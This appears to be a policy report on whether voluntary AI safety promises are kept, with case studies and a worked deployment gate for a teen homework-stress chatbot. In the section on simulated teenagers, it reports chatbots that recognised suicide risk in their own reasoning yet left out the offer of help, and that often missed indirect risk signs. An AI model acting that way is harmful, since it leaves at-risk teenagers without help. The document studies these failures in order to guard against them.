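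California's moratorium also resembles a launch date more than a deployment gate, because unless the legislature acts first, it ends in 2031 whether or not anyone has shown that the toys are safe. It bans manufacture as well as sale, with no exception for research, so a Californian startup apparently can't even build a prototype for a supervised trial, and evidence of safety will have to come from outside the state.

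The United States has no comparable federal rule. In December 2025, senators wrote to AI toy companies about inappropriate content and manipulation. In March 2026, two senators urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mattel and other toymakers, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Senator Duckworth's office, 2026). A new European Union toy safety regulation will require manufacturers to assess the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health. Unlike California's ban, it requires evidence before a toy goes on sale, but its main requirements do not apply until August 2030.

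## Whether voluntary safety promises are kept

No regulator made FoloToy audit its toys. A small developer can likewise publish a condition that no law requires, such as "no unsupervised use by minors until an outside clinician has read 1,000 conversations". Nobody appears to have measured how often small AI developers keep promises like this. The closest evidence, from children's apps, school software, health trials and large AI companies, suggests that many promises are broken and that outsiders often can't tell whether a promise has been kept.

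### What independent developers publish

Some published safety statements sound like gates but describe only how a product works now. In its *Companion Chatbot Safety & Disclosure Policy* (2025), Catloaf Software, a small developer of companion chatbots, says it adds protections when it knows a user is under 18. It learns this from the platform or from which of two buttons the user chooses. A statement like this doesn't commit a developer to hold anything back until the product passes a test. The policy may also not be entirely voluntary, since Catloaf dated it 11 December 2025, three weeks before California began requiring companion chatbot operators to publish a safety protocol.

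A university team in Switzerland came closer to a gate with its medical language model, released in November 2023. In the notes for EPFL LLM Team's *Meditron-7B*, the researchers advise against medical use without further testing, including randomised trials in real practice. This specifies the evidence required, but other people can download the model and ignore the advice. The hosting service Replicate reproduces the warning, which still binds nobody. The team has at least been consistent, since the notes for a later version, *Meditron3-8B*, still label it as research-only and not validated for medical use.

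These examples are not a representative sample, and a lack of reported breaches would not show that other developers keep their promises. If 100 developers promised that a person would read every conversation, 40 of them stopped early, and outsiders noticed one breach in 20, the public would hear of two. Breaches can go unnoticed because users can't see whether anyone is still reading, journalists rarely investigate an app with 300 users, and a founder can delete the promise from her website.

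### Hippocratic AI's changing conditions

The clearest traceable promise comes from a company that is far from small. Hippocratic AI makes voice agents that phone patients about matters such as kidney disease or preparing for surgery, and it had raised $120 million by March 2024. That month Hippocratic AI (2024) announced that the agents "won't be allowed to speak with patients unsupervised" until it had completed the third phase of safety testing. It has also stated two other conditions for release:

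| When the company stated it | Condition | What the company later reported |
|---|---|---|
| At its launch in 2023 | No role goes live until professionals who do that job agree it is ready and safe | Testing by thousands of nurses, but no published vote for each role |
| March 2024 | No unsupervised calls until 5,000 nurses, 500 physicians and partner health systems have tested the product | 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians by April 2025 |
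| January 2025, describing an earlier agreement | No launch until the product is as safe as a human nurse | Condition met by its second model, Polaris 2.0 |

Pipeline's *Hippocratic AI Launches as First Safety-Focused Model for Healthcare* records Hippocratic AI's launch promise. By April 2025, the company had passed its target for nurses but reached only 53% of its target for physicians, according to figures in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* by its chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025). Bhimani also wrote that over 95% of patient calls could run "on auto-pilot". Fierce Healthcare's *Hippocratic AI banks $141M series B, hits 'unicorn' status* (2025) reports that 16 clients were already using the agents by January 2025, and in March the company counted more than 1.85 million patient calls.

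The company may still have kept its promise. Physicians at partner health systems may have tested the agents without appearing in the total, and "auto-pilot" may still involve some supervision, since the company told Fierce Healthcare that it reviews a subset of calls. But none of these announcements reports that phase three was complete, the condition for unsupervised calls. The company's more recent *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* gives a total of over 7,700 clinicians without separating nurses from physicians, so an outsider can't use it to check the target of 500.

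Whether Polaris 2.0 met the condition about human nurses depends on which errors count. Hippocratic AI (2025) said that it had. In the company's tests, Polaris 2.0 gave correct advice 98.75% of the time, compared with 81.16% for nurses, and advice that could cause minor harm 0.13% of the time, compared with 4.12%. But it gave advice that could cause severe harm 0.10% of the time, compared with 0.00% for nurses and 0.06% for the previous model. The nurses' rate may be zero because there were few test calls, but the company's 2024 announcement does not give the number. Even so, a gate with a separate limit for severe harm might have stopped Polaris 2.0. The company reports a severe-harm rate of 0.00% for the model that followed.

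### Children's apps that claimed to follow the law

*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) is the most thorough test of developers' promises to children. It examined 5,855 popular free Android apps. To join Google's family programme, the developers had all agreed that their apps complied with COPPA, the US federal law on children's data. The law already required compliance, but Google seemed to do little to check the developers' assurances.

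The researchers ran each app for ten minutes on a phone that recorded which data the app read and where it sent them. A program tapped and swiped at random. If random taps could make an app send a child's location, the developer had not obtained verifiable consent from a parent.

About 57% of the apps may have violated COPPA. Some 4.8% shared location or contact details without consent, and 40% shared personal information without reasonable security. The true share of violations could be higher, because the software missed 39% of the screens a human tester found in a comparison. It could also be lower, because COPPA has exemptions the software could not assess.

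Certification did not seem to help. The researchers found 237 apps approved by one of seven organisations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had authorised to certify compliance. Of these apps, 24 (10.1%) sent location or contact details without consent, about double the rate for the whole sample. But TRUSTe had approved ten of the 24. Without TRUSTe's apps the rate was 6.6% (14 of 213), and for apps approved by the Children's Advertising Review Unit it was only 1 in 66. The numbers are small, and the researchers had to find most of the certified apps through web searches. Even so, a school would be wise to ask what a certifier tested.

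This audit is probably the evidence here that applies best to small AI developers, because the researchers suspected that many violations were accidents, caused by developers adding other companies' advertising and analytics software without understanding its settings. One studio, Libii, labelled one of its princess games as covered by COPPA and another as not covered. A founder who rents a language model can just as easily make a false promise about what her supplier does with children's messages. The audit provides no evidence on promises of human review, though, because a phone can't record whether a clinician has read a conversation.

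### The Student Privacy Pledge

Companies that sell software to schools once had a student privacy pledge. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, created it with a software trade association in 2014. It contained about a dozen commitments on handling pupils' data, and nearly 500 companies signed, according to the Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025). THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022) reports that the Forum removed a signatory for the first time in August 2022. The company, Illuminate Education, had suffered a data breach that affected schools across the country.

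One removal in eight years is more likely to mean that few people were checking than that almost everyone complied, given what Reyes and colleagues found when they checked apps. A large breach becomes public without an audit, but a company that quietly uses pupils' data for advertising may never be noticed. The promises also had gaps. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Ferrari (2021) argued in *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge* that loopholes gave schools and parents "false assurance".

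The Future of Privacy Forum retired its Student Privacy Pledge on 25 April 2025. It explained that more than 40 states had since passed student privacy laws, which bind companies whether or not they signed the pledge. EdSurge's *Edtech's Privacy Pledge Is Going Away* (2025) reports a concern that state rules do too little about student tracking. For a startup selling a chatbot to schools, the pledge is a close precedent for promises about data but not for promises about safety, because it did not cover what software might tell a pupil.

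### Trials that nobody published

Researchers who register a trial tell the public what they plan to measure, and participants reasonably expect to see the results. In *Nonpublication Rates and Characteristics of Registered Randomized Clinical Trials in Digital Health*, Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues (2018) followed up 556 trials that ended between 2010 and 2013. About five years after the last of them ended, 150 (27%) still had no published main result. Industry-funded trials went unpublished about 1.5 times as often as others, but there were only 38 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

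The record for AI looks worse. Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, found that only 65 of 316 registered studies (20.6%) had disclosed results within three years of completion, though the share was 36.5% for randomised trials. Some of the difference from the earlier study arises because Maru and colleagues allowed less time and relied on automated searches, which miss papers that omit the trial's registration number.

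Regulation may help. Within three years of finishing, 23.7% of studies under the FDA's authority had posted results on the official registry, compared with 4.1% of other studies. The two groups probably differed in other ways, and some studies had finished too recently to have had the full three years.

Small developers probably disclose less than either set of researchers did, because many never register their pilots, so outsiders don't know when a result is missing. If ten startups each run a pilot and only the three with good results publish, a hospital comparing products will see three successes and no failures.

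### Large AI companies and the White House

Sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects from testing their models to protecting children. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

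A company could keep its promise and still score low if it did not disclose what it had done. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model, but some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

High scores could be just as misleading. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking audio and images. Meta's work with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitments were so vague that the two scorers, even with a detailed rubric, initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgments, so a parent would have little chance of working out whether a company had kept a promise.

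Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. This result is the most relevant to a deployment gate because those teams are the most likely to object to a release. A startup has no such team and gets less attention from journalists and officials than these companies do, so it would probably score lower on the same 30 questions. But it can make one narrow promise and publish proof of keeping it, which is easier than documenting eight broad ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to the company making them and publicly verifiable.

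### What makes a promise binding

A voluntary promise becomes binding when someone outside the company can penalize the company for breaking it. In the United States, the FTC can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If an app's website falsely says that a clinician reads every conversation, the FTC may be able to act even if no law requires that safeguard. When the Future of Privacy Forum removed Illuminate Education from its Student Privacy Pledge, it also referred the company to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York. The Forum's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* warns that publicly claiming to follow the pledge while breaking it may be deceptive.

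The FTC has enforced this kind of duty over children's data. In 2015, two app studios, LAI Systems and Retro Dream, settled for $360,000 after letting other companies collect identifiers from children, so small firms can't assume the FTC will overlook them. In 2016, it fined the advertising network InMobi $1 million for collecting the locations of users, including children, without proper consent, which Reyes and colleagues call "deceptive collection". But enforcement leaves gaps, as Reyes and colleagues later found two children's apps that still contained a version of InMobi's software with the same tracking.

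Deception law works better against false statements about the present than against abandoned plans. A developer who promises to wait for 1,000 reviewed conversations and then openly lowers the number to 500 may not have deceived anyone. Users who signed up because of the original promise would still have a fair complaint.

A contract can hold a developer to a voluntary safety promise, because the customer can refuse changes to the promise and stop paying. Many states already require a school district to sign a contract or data agreement before it shares pupils' records, so the district could add a deployment gate to that document. This doesn't help people who download an app at home, since the company writes the terms.

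An ethics board's power ends with the study, but a developer can strengthen the board's oversight by stating in the study plan that she will not reduce human review until the board has seen the results. An insurer's influence can last longer. If a founder tells her insurer that a clinician checks every reply, then ends the clinician's contract without telling the insurer, it may refuse to pay a claim. That gives her a reason to keep the promise even when users can't check whether she does, provided that the policy covers AI.

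For a two-person company, the most direct arrangement is to give a named outsider the power to stop a release. The founders could set up their software so that nobody can switch off human review without her approval, and agree in writing not to dismiss her for refusing. They could still override her, since they control the company, but they would have to do it knowingly and leave a record. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill that is not law, would give the state a similar power. A chatbot would have to pass a state-overseen evaluation of foreseeable harms to minors before release, and a developer could not prove that it had taken enough care just by following industry norms.

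### Whether penalties discourage promises

Hippocratic AI is open to criticism partly because it published numbers. If it had promised only to "test thoroughly", nobody could compare 265 physicians with 500. A startup's lawyer might conclude that promising nothing is safer, and Utah's HB 452 similarly encourages vague safety policies. If regulators punish only companies that make promises, careful companies may stop making them.

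Nearly 500 companies signed the Student Privacy Pledge even though regulators could enforce it, which is some evidence that enforceability doesn't deter companies from signing. But the Future of Privacy Forum, which ran the pledge, removed no company for eight years, so the companies may have thought the risk was tiny. More of them might have refused to sign if penalties had been frequent.

Customers can also pressure companies to make safety promises. A school, for example, can refuse to buy a chatbot that has no written deployment gate. Parents choosing an app at home have much less bargaining power. A legal minimum would work better for them because it would also cover companies that make no promises.

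Regulators can also distinguish between changing a promise and hiding the change. Suppose a founder has promised that a clinician will read every conversation, but runs short of money and can afford to have only half of them read. If she announces this a month ahead, users can leave or ask for their data back, and a fine would mainly teach other founders to promise less. If she says nothing, users keep trusting a safeguard that no longer exists, and she deserves the fine. With children or very ill patients, an announcement in the app isn't enough, because they may not read or understand it. The founder should tell the parent, school or clinic responsible for the user, and have every conversation reviewed until that party agrees to the change or the user leaves.

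## A worked gate for a two-person developer

Suppose two founders want to publish a safety promise that they can keep and a school can check. Their product is a chatbot for pupils aged 13 to 17 who are stressed about homework. It runs on a rented model, is available from 4 pm to 7 pm on school days, and helps pupils plan their work or calm down before a test. In the pilot, 60 pupils have 20 conversations each over ten weeks, and a counsellor approves every reply before the pupil sees it.

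The gate determines whether the company can move to retrospective review, in which replies go straight to pupils and a counsellor reads every conversation the same evening. Before writing the gate, the founders need to know how much they can learn from a pilot of this size.

### What 1,200 clean conversations would show

If the counsellor finds no harmful reply in 1,200 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.25%. The chatbot could still give a harmful reply in up to 250 of every 100,000 conversations.

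Because the conversations come from only 60 pupils, they are not independent, and the true bound is higher. The within-user correlation, ρ, measures how alike one pupil's conversations are, from 0 if they are no more alike than those of different pupils to 1 if they are all the same. The effective sample is the total number of conversations divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number per pupil. It is roughly the number of independent conversations that would provide the same information. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, the effective sample is about 414, and the bound rises to about 0.7%.

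The 0.1 is a guess, and the founders can't improve it using a pilot with no harmful replies. They could estimate ρ from something more common, such as replies that the counsellor marks as unhelpful. Spreading the same 1,200 conversations across more pupils would lower the bound. With 240 pupils having five conversations each, the effective sample would be about 857 and the bound would be 0.35%. If 12 of the original 60 pupils are aged 13, the bound for that age group is about 3.6%.

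### Why 12 crises are too few

The chatbot also has a hard stop that alerts the counsellor when there are signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or abuse. The founders need to know the detection software's sensitivity, the share of real crises it catches.

Slingshot's team has since checked some of the Ash conversations that its software did not flag. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) drew a random sample of 600 conversations from a set of 20,000, and clinicians read them without seeing the software's results. Six conversations (1%) contained suicidal or self-harm content. An automated judge flagged all six, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 54% to 100%. Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot, and the users had agreed to share their data, so 1% is only a starting guess for the rate among pupils with homework stress.

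At that rate, the founders' pilot would include about 12 crises. If the software caught all 12, they could conclude only that its sensitivity exceeds about 78% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). To show that it exceeds 95%, they would need 59 crises without a miss (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05), or about 5,900 conversations. With one miss, they would need 93 crises and about 9,300 conversations. These figures are optimistic, because the 12 crises might come from only four or five pupils.

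The pilot therefore provides enough evidence to move to same-evening reading, because a counsellor would still find a missed crisis within hours. The founders should wait until they have the 5,900 conversations before moving to sampling, because a missed crisis might then go unread. With 100 pupils each having two conversations a week, this takes about 30 weeks, most of a school year.

### Simulated teenagers and written cases

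The founders can test many more crises before the pilot by having one language model play a pupil and another, the judge, mark the chatbot's replies. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for ages 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions in which the simulated teenager disclosed more or less, accepted or declined help, or pushed back against a refusal. Across 18 chatbots, the failure rate was 43.3%, and it fell to 24.9% when the researchers added a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the model to put safety first.

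Those rates overstate how often a homework conversation would go wrong, because the scenarios concentrated on risky subjects and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of the scenario. But the added prompt didn't help with the founders' hardest problem, indirect signs of suicide risk. The chatbots failed to respond properly to these signs in 52% of cases with or without it. Some chatbots flagged the danger in their saved reasoning but left out the offer of help because the teenager had already refused it. The founders therefore need separate software to detect crises, as well as a good prompt.

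Mock and colleagues published their marking criteria but withheld the full scenarios, some of which involve requests for suicide methods. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) offers a free test of responses to suicide risk that a small team can run itself. It recommends 100 simulated users with two conversations each, of up to 30 turns. The test covers only the chatbot's text, so the founders would have to check separately that an alert reaches the counsellor. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version of the test with clinicians' ratings, but that version had no simulated users under 18.

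Several tests for younger users are also available. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* describes 1,380 open-source scenarios, including one in which a teenager wants to hide self-harm marks before a gym class. Many of the failures came after a safe first reply, so the founders should test whole conversations. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) has a separate set for ages 13 to 17, but its 200 prompts came from test sets centred on adults, according to *CAREBench* (2026). The test in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) covers only ages 7 to 11.

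Simulated users are generally easier for a chatbot to handle than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations about everyday tasks with simulated versions. The real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while general-purpose models playing them wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also disclosed more about themselves and were more easily satisfied, so a chatbot tested on them may look better than it is. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians judged that simulated users disclosed the instructed amount in only 37% of ratings. That mismatch matters because a pupil who only hints at a crisis is the hardest to detect.

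Real users are also less predictable. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. Ash's safety classifier missed the code, though its main model interpreted it correctly. Two of the four published tests the researchers tried were so easy that every model scored close to 100%.

Cases written by experts give the founders more control over what they test, though a model playing the patient may depart from the case. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, found that their first simulated patient invented and changed its medical history, so they gave later ones a fixed set of memories. In a small comparison using these patients, an older model, GPT-4o, gathered 88% of the relevant facts, while six clinicians gathered 39%. But the model established the details of a safety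 concern only 33% of the time, compared with 67% for the clinicians, a weakness that a single overall score would have hidden.

A failure in simulation is a good reason for the founders to delay the pilot, but they still need to run it if the software passes. They ask their counsellor to write 60 separate crisis scenarios, half of which only hint at the crisis, and the software has to catch every one. The result applies only to the kinds of crisis she thought of. A few 17-year-olds could make the ordinary scenarios more realistic by rewriting them in their own words, but the founders should not show them the crisis ones.

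### When reviewers disagree

In Bentley and colleagues' study, the three clinicians who rated each of 90 simulated conversations disagreed about 25% of the time, most often because one chose the best rating and another the worst. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement when three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies. Reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was lowest for suicide and self-harm. The disagreements were systematic, since one psychiatrist might put immediate safety first while another cared more about keeping the person talking.

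Bentley and colleagues' clinicians scored 0.77 on a similar measure. These clinicians worked for the same company, trained together and answered narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot had given a valid crisis line. The founders can copy the narrow questions, but they also need a rule for settling disagreements. In their pilot, a second counsellor reads every conversation afterwards, and a reply counts as harmful if either counsellor marks it so. This follows Jafari's advice, quoted by Myers in *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing*, to preserve disagreement rather than average it away. Averaging the counsellors' ratings could pass a reply that one of them considered dangerous.

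An automated judge would be cheaper than a second counsellor but less reliable. The four judges that Bentley and colleagues tried caught between 77% and 85% of the replies that clinicians rated as highly harmful. Mock and colleagues' newer judge matched the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but most of that agreement was on whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 judgments about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66.

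Two counsellors will still miss some errors, so the founders plant 30 harmful replies in the queue. If the counsellors together catch 27 (90%), the effective sample falls from 414 to about 372 and the bound rises to 0.8%.

### Testing until the chatbot passes

A fairly safe chatbot can easily fail this gate. If it gives a harmful reply in one conversation in 1,000, it has only a 30% chance of completing 1,200 independent conversations without one. After a failure, the founders will be tempted to make a small fix and start again, or to wait for a clean stretch.

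A criterion such as "no unsafe reply in the last 300 conversations" makes this mistake easy. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe reply in 1% of conversations. It has a 5% chance of completing its first 300 conversations without one, but a 43% chance of completing 300 in a row without one at some point in its first 1,200. The founders should therefore fix both the starting point and the number of conversations in advance.

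They should also limit the number of attempts. If they allow two, a chatbot that is exactly at the limit should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing each one, so that its total chance of passing stays at about 5%. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 3.7, because the natural logarithm of 0.025 is about −3.7. With the corrections for repeated use and missed errors, a clean pilot supports an upper bound of about 1% (3.7/372). The founders should publish this figure, which is four times the simple estimate.

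Rerunning the 60 crisis scenarios until the software catches them all would be the same mistake, so every run goes into the record.

### After a new model or prompt

In Mock and colleagues' scenarios without the added prompt, the best chatbot failed 14% of the time and the worst failed 62% of the time, so switching models could invalidate all the founders' earlier results. Changing the prompt also had a large effect on the failure rate.

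Repeating the whole pilot after every change would be expensive, and the founders might delay a fix that pupils need. A reasonable compromise is to first run the old and new versions on the same 60 scenarios and on the most difficult conversations from the pilot. If the new version does at least as well, a counsellor approves every reply in the next 300 conversations. If these come from 60 pupils with five conversations each, a clean result gives an upper bound of about 1.4%, before any correction for missed errors. That bound is acceptable only while someone still reads every reply. The count towards 5,900 also starts again.

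To catch changes the supplier makes to the model, the founders also run the 60 scenarios every week. A chatbot that handles each scenario correctly 99% of the time will still fail at least one in 45% of weeks, so after a single failure, a founder should read the conversation and run that scenario another 20 times. If it fails again in those runs, the chatbot goes back to live approval.

### The gate on one page

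The names and version numbers here are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Chatbot 1.3, with the supplier's exact model version, prompt 14 and crisis detector 5 |
| Next stage | Replies go straight to up to 100 pupils; a counsellor reads every conversation the same evening |
| Before the pilot | The detector catches all 60 written crises; parents have signed consent forms; the DPIA is complete |
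| Criterion | In the first 1,200 conversations, neither counsellor marks a reply harmful, the detector catches every crisis, and the counsellors catch at least 27 of 30 planted errors |
| Evidence | 60 pupils, 20 conversations each, on one version |
| Attempts | Two at most; the record includes both |
| Decider | Dr Leah Moran, an outside psychologist on a fixed fee; the founders may not overrule a refusal |
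| Dates | Signed on 11 January 2027; decision within 14 days of the last conversation |
| Stop rule | The chatbot closes the same day if a harmful reply reaches a pupil or nobody answers a crisis alert within five minutes |
| Rollback | After the move, one harmful reply or missed crisis returns every pupil to live approval for at least 300 conversations |
| Open risks | Up to 1% of conversations may contain a harmful reply; the detector may miss up to 22% of crises; evidence on 13-year-olds is weak |

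Dr Moran and the school each receive a copy before the first pupil logs in. The open risks matter most to the school, because a head teacher who reads only "no harmful replies in 1,200 conversations" would probably think the chatbot is safer than the evidence shows.

### The hazard log in England's DCB0129

Makers of health software in England already have to keep a similar record under NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), a standard better known as DCB0129. It has applied since July 2018 and has a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The standard covers health services and adult social care, so it probably doesn't cover a homework chatbot sold only to schools. It would become relevant if an NHS mental health service offered the chatbot to its young patients.

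DCB0129 requires the maker to keep a hazard log and to name a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk. The log lists the ways the product could harm a patient, with the cause, severity and likelihood of each, the measures against it, and the risk that remains. The founders might list a crisis alert going to a phone with a flat battery. The measure against it could be a second phone that rings after two minutes.

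A hazard log covers problems that a clean pilot can miss, since the phone might stay charged for all ten weeks. But the maker chooses its own level of acceptable risk, and the standard does not specify how many clean conversations are enough. Also, the safety officer can be an employee, whereas Dr Moran's pay doesn't depend on the company's success. The founders would do well to keep both documents and note beside each serious hazard which part of the gate tests it.

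A companion standard, DCB0160, covers the organisations that use the software. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that these organisations can ask the maker for its DCB0129 documents. A school could ask for them too. NHS England consulted on improving both standards until 11 September 2026, so the requirements may change.

### Reviewer hours and cost

These estimates assume that reviewers cost $60 an hour and take five minutes to read and mark a conversation.

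| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write 60 crisis scenarios, at 20 minutes each | 20 | $1,200 |
| Train the counsellors and agree on the marking questions | 10 | $600 |
| Approve replies live, three hours a day for 50 school days | 150 | $9,000 |
| Read all 1,200 conversations a second time | 100 | $6,000 |
| Pay the outside psychologist to review the results | 10 | $600 |
| **Total for the pilot** | **290** | **$17,400** |
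| Read 5,900 conversations before any move to sampling | 492 | $29,500 |

One counsellor can manage the live approvals. The pilot produces about 24 conversations a day, and if each lasts 15 minutes, she has two open at a time on average. After the gate, reading each conversation costs $5, or $10 a week for a pupil who uses the chatbot twice. If the founders can't charge schools enough to cover this, they can't afford the next stage, because its safety depends on the reading.

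They could save $7,500 on the pilot by recruiting 30 pupils and opening for half as long each day, but the upper bound would then be about 2%. That might be low enough for a chatbot that only helps pupils plan their homework, but it is hard to defend for one that invites them to talk about stress.

The founders should also recruit more reviewers than they need. Of the 21 clinicians who agreed to take part in Shi and colleagues' study, only 12 finished, although the task took about 25 minutes. In the first half of the Ash audit, Slingshot's clinicians could not keep up with the flagged conversations, so the team raised the threshold for sending conversations to them. The founders can avoid changing their threshold mid-pilot by capping daily conversations at the number their counsellors can read.
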